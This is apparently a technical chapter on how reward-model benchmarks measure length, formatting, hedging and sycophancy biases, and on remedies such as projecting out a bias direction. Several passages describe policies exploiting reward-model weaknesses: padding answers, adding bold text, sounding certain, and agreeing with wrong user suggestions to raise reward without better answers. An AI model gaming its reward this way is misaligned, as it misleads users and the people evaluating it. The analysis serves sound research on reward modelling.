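Dividing by length helps in DPO because the implicit reward is a sum that grows with the number of tokens. GRPO's reward is already one number per answer, so it needs no such correction, and dividing by length only weakens the signal on long answers. SimPO and length-normalized DPO may have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they divide the update by length along with the reward, so a long rejected answer is pushed down less per token than a short one. That could be one reason SimPO's answers were so often longer than DPO's.

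## What reward-model benchmarks show and what they miss

Researchers can work out how DPO or GRPO treats long answers by reading the loss, but a trained reward model has no formula short enough to read, so they test it on a benchmark. Each item has a prompt, an answer known to be better, and one or more worse answers. The reward model scores every answer separately and gets the item right if the better answer scores highest. Its accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy with one worse answer and 25% with three.

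### RewardBench

The first widely used benchmark of this kind was RewardBench, from Ai2 and the University of Washington. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put together 2,985 pairs in four parts:

| Part | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated | From a much weaker model, or poorly rated |
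| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often a polished answer to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one that sounds harmful | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code, or a reference solution to a maths problem | Code with a bug, or a wrong solution from a version of GPT-4 |

The overall score is a weighted average of the four parts and a fifth, made up of older preference test sets, which counts half as much as each of the others. In the 2024 results, the best open model, the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM, scored 89.0% overall, with 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard.

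Many models did much worse on Chat Hard. Starling-RM-34B picked the right answer in 91% of Chat Hard's ordinary instruction pairs, but in only 31% of the pairs where the wrong answer responds to a closely related instruction. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model systematically scored the wrong answers higher. It probably learned to reward good writing whether or not it answers the prompt.

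### Length as a clue to the right answer

Lambert and colleagues knew of Singhal and colleagues' finding of length bias in reward models, and intended the chosen answers to be about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. For one Chat subset they took answers from two models of very different quality but similar average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters). More than ten reward models scored above 90% on it, so they could evidently recognise a better chat answer without relying much on length. However, similar averages don't guarantee similar lengths within each pair, and the group said more detailed statistical tests were needed.

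In the 2024 paper that introduced FLAMe, a family of judge models, Google researchers counted how often the longer answer in a RewardBench pair was the correct one. It was in 79.1% of Chat pairs, 29.6% of Chat Hard pairs and 6.5% of the maths pairs in Reasoning. The intended design therefore failed in Chat, where the chosen answer was usually longer. Length gives away the answer just as badly in maths, because the chosen answer was almost always shorter.

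Some of this follows from how the pairs came about. A strong model's chat answer is often more thorough than a weak model's, and a reference solution is probably terser than one a chatbot writes out step by step. But a scorer that has learned these regularities can do well without judging quality at all. The table gives the accuracy of three rules that look only at length. (The last two rows assume that no two answers are equally long.)

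| Rule | Chat | Chat Hard | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 79.1% | 29.6% | 6.5% |
| Always pick the shorter answer | 20.9% | 70.4% | 93.5% |
| Longer in Chat, shorter in the other two | 79.1% | 70.4% | 93.5% |

A reward model that always scored longer answers higher would lose more on these three categories than it gained. But a model could average 81% by scoring longer answers higher for some types of question and shorter answers higher for others. Its 70.4% on Chat Hard would have beaten 19 of the 20 leading open models in the 2024 paper.

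No reward model would follow the third rule exactly, because the prompts in Chat and Chat Hard are too similar to tell apart reliably, but maths problems are easy to recognise. A reward model trained on maths solutions where the correct ones are shorter than the incorrect ones could learn to prefer short answers to maths questions and long answers elsewhere. Its RewardBench score would rise, and a policy trained against it might then shorten its mathematical reasoning and pad its other answers.

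Another result in the RewardBench paper fits this account. A DPO policy can serve as a reward model through its implicit reward. Lambert and colleagues tested 14 such policies with and without the reference model. Without it, the score is a sum of log probabilities, which are all negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. Removing the reference model lowered average accuracy for all 14 policies, by 4.5 to 18 points, but raised accuracy on Reasoning for 11 of them. Penalising length tends to favour the correct answer in the maths pairs. This may not fully explain the rise, since half of the Reasoning score comes from code, where the two answers often differ by only one or two tokens.

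### The same answers in three styles

A benchmark can separate length from correctness by including both right and wrong answers at several lengths. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, right and wrong, so a reward model could seldom succeed by recognising the style of a better model. For chat, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

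Each answer then appears in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In chat, the correct answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens, respectively. Comparing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which the researchers sort into three groups. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy group, both answers have the same style in the Normal group, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard group.

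In an invented example, a reward model gives a response 1 point for being correct, 1.5 for detail and 1.5 for formatting.

| | Wrong, short (0) | Wrong, detailed (1.5) | Wrong, formatted (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short (1)** | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| **Correct, detailed (2.5)** | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| **Correct, formatted (4)** | Passes | Passes | Passes |

This model gets every comparison right in the Easy and Normal groups and every comparison wrong in the Hard group. Its average of 67% would have placed it 12th among the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. An ordinary benchmark in which good answers tend to be longer would consist mainly of comparisons like those in the lower left of the table, so the model would look perfect.

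Real reward models showed a milder version of the same pattern. These are some of the results from 2024:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4% | 70.7% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
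| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork's model had the best average score but did worse than chance in the Hard group. It was right on only 28.4% of hard maths comparisons and 30.7% of hard code comparisons. However, seven of the 20 leading models scored above 50% in the Hard group.

SOLAR, by contrast, was most accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, as a model biased toward short, plain answers would be. High accuracy in the Hard group therefore doesn't prove that a reward model ignores style. Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy is more informative, because its sign shows whether the bias favors elaborate or plain answers. The difference is 42 points for Skywork's model and −12 for SOLAR.

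A model related to URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B showed this bias on a chat question about Schrödinger's cat, scoring a longer wrong answer above a shorter correct one. It gave 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly named quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which made it wrong. Adding a seven-word closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

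Nvidia's Nemotron was meant to avoid this by scoring correctness and verbosity separately. When Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores, the correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety part, where one answer refuses and the other complies. In maths and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped, so a separate verbosity score doesn't help much there.

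RM-Bench probably overstates the harm from style somewhat. Its short answers are GPT-4o's summaries of the detailed ones, and in chat they are about a tenth as long. Someone might reasonably prefer a full and mostly accurate explanation with one mistake to a correct answer of 40 tokens, but the benchmark counts that preference as an error. The matched comparisons also differ somewhat in length, since the detailed wrong answers in chat average 406 tokens, 55 more than the correct ones.

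### Nine reward models put to a vote

Researchers use these benchmarks to choose a reward model for training, so a benchmark score should predict how good the trained policy will be. Testing this properly requires training a policy with each reward model and comparing the policies. Frick, Li and colleagues at Berkeley (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using nine recent reward models chosen for their popularity and high RewardBench scores.

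All nine policies started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same 8,000 prompts, with 16 sampled answers per prompt. Each reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and another, at a randomly drawn rank, became the rejected one. The group trained a policy with DPO on each reward model's pairs, then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote. They collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024, which gave each policy's score a 95% margin of error of 8 to 10 points.

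| Reward model used | Arena score | Change from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | +11 |
| *None (the starting policy)* | 1178 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 |
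| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 |

Four reward models clearly improved the policy, and four did not improve it. The best raised the policy's score by 38 points, which on the Arena's scale means winning about 55% of votes against the starting policy. Larger reward models were not consistently better. InternLM's 7-billion-parameter model did better than its 20-billion one, and the largest reward model came last.

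RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results, so the ranking near the top of RewardBench was no use for choosing among good reward models. The correlation doesn't show that a higher RewardBench score makes for a worse policy. The group had picked nine models that already scored well, so the differences between them were small, and a correlation over nine points can easily be negative by chance.

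RM-Bench's ranking predicts these votes no better. Five of the nine reward models are in its top 20. The two with the highest RM-Bench averages, from Skywork and Nvidia, did not improve the policy, while InternLM2-7B, which had the lowest average, produced the best policy of the five. The Arena's voters may themselves like long, formatted answers, in which case their votes would show little benefit from a reward model's resistance to style bias.

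Frick and colleagues used the experiment to design a benchmark, PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). One part has 16,038 human votes on answers from 20 models. The other has prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 sampled answers from a single model, which is closer to what a reward model scores in training. A baseline using only verbosity was right on 46% of the pairs in the second part, and on 31% of the coding pairs, so length is a poor guide to correctness when the answers all come from one model.

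Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena results best, with a reported correlation of 0.77. This figure is likely to shrink with new reward models, because the researchers compared many metrics over many categories on the same nine policies, and the best of so many correlations will be high partly by luck. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the trained policy's performance better than its average across categories did, which may be a more useful finding. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one domain. When they adjusted the Arena scores for style, accuracy on human votes became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted the scores as well as before.

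Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test of their own on policies that Ai2 had trained with PPO against four different reward models. RM-Bench accuracy correlated at 0.55 with the policies' results on maths, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They call the 0.55 correlation moderate, but its p-value is 0.07, and they seem to have treated four reward models on three kinds of task as 12 independent observations. Their result most relevant to length bias is based on only four data points. The better a reward model did on hard chat comparisons, the less its policy's score on a chat benchmark fell after an adjustment for length and formatting.

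### RewardBench 2 and the lineage of the reward model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is Ai2's rebuilt version of its benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them written by real chatbot users and not used in earlier tests. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety and focus), each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts with many right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow.

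Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new version than on the old one. Much of this drop could come from the format. If a reward model prefers the right answer to any one wrong answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will rank the right answer above three wrong ones only 73% of the time (0.9³). The drop is therefore weak evidence that the old version overrated reward models. Scores on the two versions also agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves, which is better evidence. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had, in effect, tuned their models to the old version. This would also help explain why the old version's ranking was not useful to Frick and colleagues.

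The paper's table of leading models has no date, but its newest entries are from 2025, so it leaves out anything released in 2026. A selection:

| Model | Overall | Precise instructions | Maths | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 98.4% |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge model) | 82.1% | 54.4% | 72.7% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge model) | 79.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 80.5% |
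| Claude Opus 4 (judge model) | 76.5% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| Ai2's Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 76.1% | 41.9% | 69.9% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 73.1% | 42.5% | 62.8% | 96.2% |

Skywork's 2025 model scored 11 points higher than its 2024 predecessor of the same size. Unlike RM-Bench, the benchmark doesn't vary length and style, so a model can rank high in this table and still be biased toward longer or shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* found biases in top-ranked models.

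Malik and colleagues then checked the scores against two uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard benchmarks. The average quality of their picks correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The answers came from Ai2's Tülu 3 8B after SFT only, because the stronger generators the researchers tried gave too many correct answers for the choice to matter much. Choosing among 16 answers is very mild optimisation, so a policy has little room to find answers that the reward model overrates.

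The same Tülu model was trained with PPO against each of 17 reward models, and scores were averaged over nine tasks. The model scored 54.1 before PPO, and a DPO version trained on the same preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, with data that match the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
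| The same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, with Skywork's data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points, but the resulting policies performed almost equally well. The correlation between benchmark score and policy performance is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models, the worst of which left the policy performing far worse than before training.

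The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 answers, yet they barely improved the policy. One of the reward models trained on flipped labels did at least as well, with a benchmark score of 42.0. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a Llama base model and differ only in their later training, so even a fairly small difference in lineage seems to matter. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty.

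They don't establish why, but they did find that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own lineage. A reward model built on Llama Instruct might therefore push a Tülu policy towards Llama's style, which would raise its reward without improving its answers. Three reward models from a single base are also weak evidence for a general rule. The Berkeley results fit it poorly, since InternLM2-7B comes from another family and improved a Llama policy, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 did not. Those policies were trained with DPO on their starting model's own answers, a use of the reward model closer to best-of-n than to PPO, so lineage may have mattered less there.

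Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each PPO run. This is sensible for comparing how good a policy can get, but it leaves out any later decline. Two reward models with equal reported results could therefore differ greatly in how soon overoptimization sets in.

### Margins and unfamiliar answers

Accuracy measures only which answer scored higher, not by how much. In the Schrödinger example, the reward model ranked the correct answer above the short wrong one by 0.01 and below the longer wrong one by 0.18, so its accuracy is 50%. Under the formula for the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 0.01 raises the odds of the correct answer over the short wrong one by about 10%, while the gap of 0.18 multiplies the odds of the longer wrong answer over the correct one by six. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favor length much more strongly than correctness.

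The Ties domain in RewardBench 2 is meant to measure the gaps between reward scores. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. Both correct answers score above the wrong one, but the gap between them is four times the gap between "green" and "brown". Training on these scores would mostly teach the policy to say "red". Part of the Ties score therefore depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

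The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model strongly prefers one answer over others of equal quality. Length bias is a fault of this kind, but Ties doesn't vary length. RM-Bench has most of the material needed to measure length bias directly, because it includes a correct answer to every prompt in three styles, but its accuracy scores only compare correct answers with wrong ones. The difference in score between the detailed and short correct answers would estimate how much length raises the reward, though it would also include any real value in the extra detail.

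Fixed answers also exclude the new answers a policy writes during optimisation, and better scoring can't fix this. A reward model may rank every benchmark answer correctly and still overrate a kind of padding that none of them contains. *Reward Bias Substitution* includes a proof that, for this reason, scores on fixed data cannot certify a bias correction.

Benchmark accuracy can still rule out a bad reward model, and a comparison across styles can show the direction of a bias before a group pays for training. When choosing among good reward models, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring model to one's own base model instead of downloading the top scorer. A university group that follows this advice has to pay for a training run that it had hoped to avoid by using an open reward model.

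## Style biases and overcorrected length in current open reward models

RM-Bench's Easy and Hard groups vary length and formatting together, so they can't show how much formatting matters on its own. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested formatting separately in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected seven open models' answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. For each answer with a given feature, such as bold text, they made an otherwise identical version without it. They built 200 pairs per feature and counted how often each scorer preferred the version with the feature.

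| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge model) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (judge model) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

A scorer that ignored formatting would choose the formatted version in about 43% to 57% of pairs. All five reward models strongly favour bold text, but they differ on other features. FsfairX chose the version with emojis in only 15% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues count only a preference for a feature as bias, so they report no emoji bias in FsfairX, but training a policy on its scores would still discourage emojis.

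OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several known biases, including length. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Formatting can also outweigh content. GPT-4 ranked one solution to a trigonometry problem below a slightly more rigorous one, but ranked the less rigorous solution first when it had bold text. Zhang and colleagues give two such cases but don't say how often this happens.

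### Do people like lists too?

Zhang and colleagues used existing Chatbot Arena votes to measure human preferences, rather than showing people their edited pairs. In those votes, lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% and 4.5%. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, bold text appeared in 42.8% of winning answers and 16.8% of losing ones. They conclude that GPT-4 generally favors formatting more than people do. However, the two sets contain different models' answers, and if stronger models use more bold text, some of GPT-4's apparent preference for it is a preference for better answers.

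*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments on five features of answers: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. A second rewrite then removed it, so that both versions had passed through the rewriter. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, and three commercial judge models.

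The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, favouring the exaggerated version far more often than people did. They disagreed least on lists, because people chose the list version about as often as the reward models did. So a strong preference for lists isn't necessarily a fault, and the 50% preference rate that Zhang and colleagues treat as unbiased may be the wrong standard for a feature that makes answers easier to read.

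### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues studied how formatting bias gets into a reward model. They removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained a given formatting feature, then added a small number of pairs that differed only in that feature, always labelling the formatted answer as preferred. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the formatted version.

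| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% is at most about 100. So few pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so a reward model can fit the label only by using the formatting. The deletions also made the test easier than real training, since no remaining pair could teach the model that a formatted answer can be worse.

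But ordinary data produced as much bias. A reward model trained on the UltraFeedback pairs with nothing deleted or added chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. In a standard version of UltraFeedback, lists appear in 34.5% of chosen answers and 27.9% of rejected ones. As with length in the 2023 experiments, the reward model amplified a modest preference in the labels into a strong one.

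Deleting all the formatted answers removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on RewardBench. Training two scores that jointly fit the labels worked better. One score is trained to track the number of bold words or list items, the other is penalised for tracking it, and only the second is used as the reward. This brought both preferences to within three points of 50% with little or no loss of accuracy, though the researchers didn't train a policy against the corrected model.

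### From the reward model to the policy

The same group optimised policies against a reward model with both biases added. Best-of-n sampling had a moderate effect. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers with bold text increased from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training had a larger effect, especially when the policy generated new answers during training. Offline DPO used answers that the SFT model had already written for 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds. In each round, the current policy generated new answers and the reward model ranked them.

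| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| A public iterative-DPO model | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |

Iterative DPO produced about six times as much bold text as offline DPO, even though both queried the reward model the same number of times. Iterative DPO scores new answers in each round, so it can reinforce formatting that the previous round encouraged.

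The public model in the last row came from the same starting model and training code, but nobody had deliberately biased its reward model. It used even more bold text, so the deliberate bias doesn't exaggerate what can happen in practice.

Win rates rose along with formatting, and controlling for length doesn't remove the effect of bold text on a GPT-4 judge. The answers may also have improved, but these figures can't separate that improvement from the effect of formatting.

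### Penalising the verbose answer

Developers have known about length bias longer than most formatting biases, and some have curated their training data to reduce it. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford, examines whether this worked. They tested five open reward models. Three are from Skywork's 2025 V2 series, which includes the leader on RewardBench 2, and one is an 8-billion-parameter model that Ai2 released with that benchmark. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era.

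Their length test uses GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, because a solution can be short or long and still be correct. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted each problem 100 times. From these attempts, the researchers took one correct solution and one incorrect one, which averaged 171 and 184 words. They then told the same model to make the correct solution much more verbose, which raised its average length to 477 words. A reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one as often after this change as before it.

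| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats the wrong one | Verbose correct solution beats the wrong one | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa has the classic bias towards longer text, which accounts for its 83.7% score. It can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when the two are about equally long. The four newer models favour shorter text. On at least a quarter of the problems, Ai2's model scored the same correct solution above the wrong answer when the solution was concise and below it when the solution was verbose.

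Fein and colleagues think this happens because the curated data taught the newer models to penalize length. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training one reward model with the curation and another without it. Ordinary maths data could have the same effect, since correct solutions are often shorter, as they are in RewardBench. The rewriting could also be the cause, because an 8-billion-parameter model will sometimes add a mistake when it triples the length of a solution. The researchers checked the original solutions but do not describe checking the longer versions.

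### How general is the overcorrection?

Other results in the same paper suggest that the penalty does not extend to long answers in general. Fein and colleagues also sampled 64 ordinary solutions to each of 807 maths problems and measured the correlation between reward and length among solutions to the same problem. For the four newer models, the correlation was between −0.02 and +0.03. On everyday prompts from AlpacaEval, it was slightly positive for the three Skywork models (0.07 to 0.13) and slightly negative for Ai2's (−0.06). The penalty therefore appeared when another model had deliberately padded a maths solution, but hardly at all among answers whose length varied naturally.

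Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models trained on older Skywork data and report a 60.1% overall preference for verbose versions of mostly everyday answers. On RM-Bench, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 usually scored the more elaborate maths answer higher even when it was wrong. The 2025 model of the same size slightly disfavours padded maths solutions. The tests differ, but the bias in maths seems to have reversed between the two Skywork models.

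In chat, however, GRPO against a 2025 Skywork reward model doubled the length of Qwen3's answers, as described earlier. That would be surprising if the reward model penalised length everywhere, although GRPO's loss can also lengthen answers by itself. The overcorrection is therefore most credible as a fault in how these reward models score long mathematical explanations. This test isn't the only evidence of the general problem, since Bu and colleagues, whom Fein and colleagues cite, had already observed in 2025 that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect.

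### Hedging, agreement, position and familiar style

The Stanford group found a larger and more consistent bias against uncertainty. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and compared the scores. They thought a good reward model should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

The reward models tended to reward directness over correctness. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice maths, the leading Skywork model preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When a reward model could not itself identify the right answer, which is when hedging would be most appropriate, its preference for direct wording was generally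 weaker but in most cases persisted. Training against such a model gives a policy an incentive to sound certain whether or not it is right.

To test sycophancy, the researchers took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user, in the form "I think the answer is ...". The reward models favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, with DeBERTa the worst and Ai2's model at 58%. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattering language instead of agreement on facts, and found a milder bias in reward models, which chose the flattering version less often than people did. Commercial judge models chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

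The order of options in a question also affected scores. On multiple-choice maths questions, accuracy for the leading Skywork model varied by 24 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last. On three other question sets, it varied by three points or less. DeBERTa was biased towards the last option, while the newer models tended to be biased towards the first. Such questions are rare in reward-model training data, so this matters less for ordinary chat.

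The evidence for the last bias, towards the writing style of particular language models, is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B (correlations of 0.18 to 0.37), and the three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 models. An unbiased reward model would do the same if text resembling a better model's tends to be better, and the analysis doesn't control for quality.

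It also found little evidence that reward models favour their own lineage. Skywork's Qwen3 8B reward model correlated at 0.17 with the style of Llama 3.1 and at only 0.06 with the style of its own base model.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

The proposed remedy needs no retraining. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, its activations. Fein and colleagues average the activations for many verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and rescale the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$ along which verbose and concise answers differ. They then remove that component from the activations $h$ of every new answer:

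$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The dot product $p\cdot h$ measures the component of $h$ along the verbosity direction. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes this component entirely, and smaller values remove part of it.

If the reward model's last step is linear, the reward is $w\cdot h$ for fixed weights $w$, and the projection changes it by $-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$. The sign of $w\cdot p$ shows whether the model rewards or penalises verbosity, so the same operation corrects either bias. In an invented example with two activations, one tracks correctness with weight 2, and the other tracks verbosity with weight −0.5.

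| Solution | Correctness | Verbosity | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Verbose, correct | 1.0 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Concise, wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The verbose correct solution scores below the wrong one before the projection and above it afterwards. With a weight of +0.5, its score would have started at 3.5 and also ended at 2.0.

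On the real GSM8K test, the projection raised the accuracy of Ai2's model on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, and that of Skywork's Qwen 8B from 71.0% to 81.4%. The leading Skywork model improved by only two points, which was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as when length is uninformative. A similar projection nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging.

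Removing the length direction seems to have small side effects. It lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call this non-inferior because the loss is reliably under five points, but that test is lenient because five points is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

The projection also helps less outside the test that defined the problem. When each reward model picked the best of 64 ordinary maths solutions, the projection raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the newer models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. For AlpacaEval prompts, the projection used a new direction computed from long and short answers to similar prompts. By a length-controlled measure, it improved the choices of four reward models but worsened those of Ai2's model, even though that model had the strongest verbosity penalty in the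 maths test.

This method works poorly for sycophancy because agreeing with the user is correct when the user is right, and the activations don't cleanly separate helpful agreement from harmful agreement. On one set of questions, removing the agreement direction from Skywork's Qwen 8B made it follow wrong suggestions less often (16.0%, down from 36.5%), but correct suggestions also helped it less often (16.8%, down from 57.0%). Model style is difficult for a similar reason, because it depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content, so no single direction captures it.

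Even the biases that projection can reduce need different amounts of it. The researchers also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, then measured the correlation between the level a reward model preferred and its own ability to answer the question. Full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the leading Skywork model, whose confidence preferences had been more informative.

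### What length should be worth

Whether a reward model overcorrects for length depends on how it should treat length. One simple target is zero correlation between reward and length, but a perfect measure of quality could miss it where longer answers are better, and a biased measure could still meet it. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates a single relationship between length and reward across all prompts. It cut the overall correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers compared in best-of-n sampling, the average magnitude of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

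Fein and colleagues instead want length to make no difference once correctness is fixed, so that verbosity alone never makes a wrong answer win. These are two requirements, and the second is weaker. If a correct solution earns two points more than a wrong one and padding lowers the reward by 0.3, length affects the reward but never makes a wrong answer win.

The weaker requirement is easier to defend because most readers would rather have 171 words than 477 on a primary-school sum, although a pupil who is stuck might want the longer explanation. But even a small penalty can have a large effect in training. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the optimal policy's odds of the concise solution over the verbose one by about 20.

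The same question arises in training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares a brevity bonus for every answer with one for correct answers only. When every answer could earn the bonus, a short wrong answer could receive about as much reward as a long correct one. Restricting the bonus to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter outputs. *ERR+* (2026) adds that a fixed penalty per token is too harsh on hard problems, which need longer answers, so its method compares each answer's length with that of other answers to the same problem.

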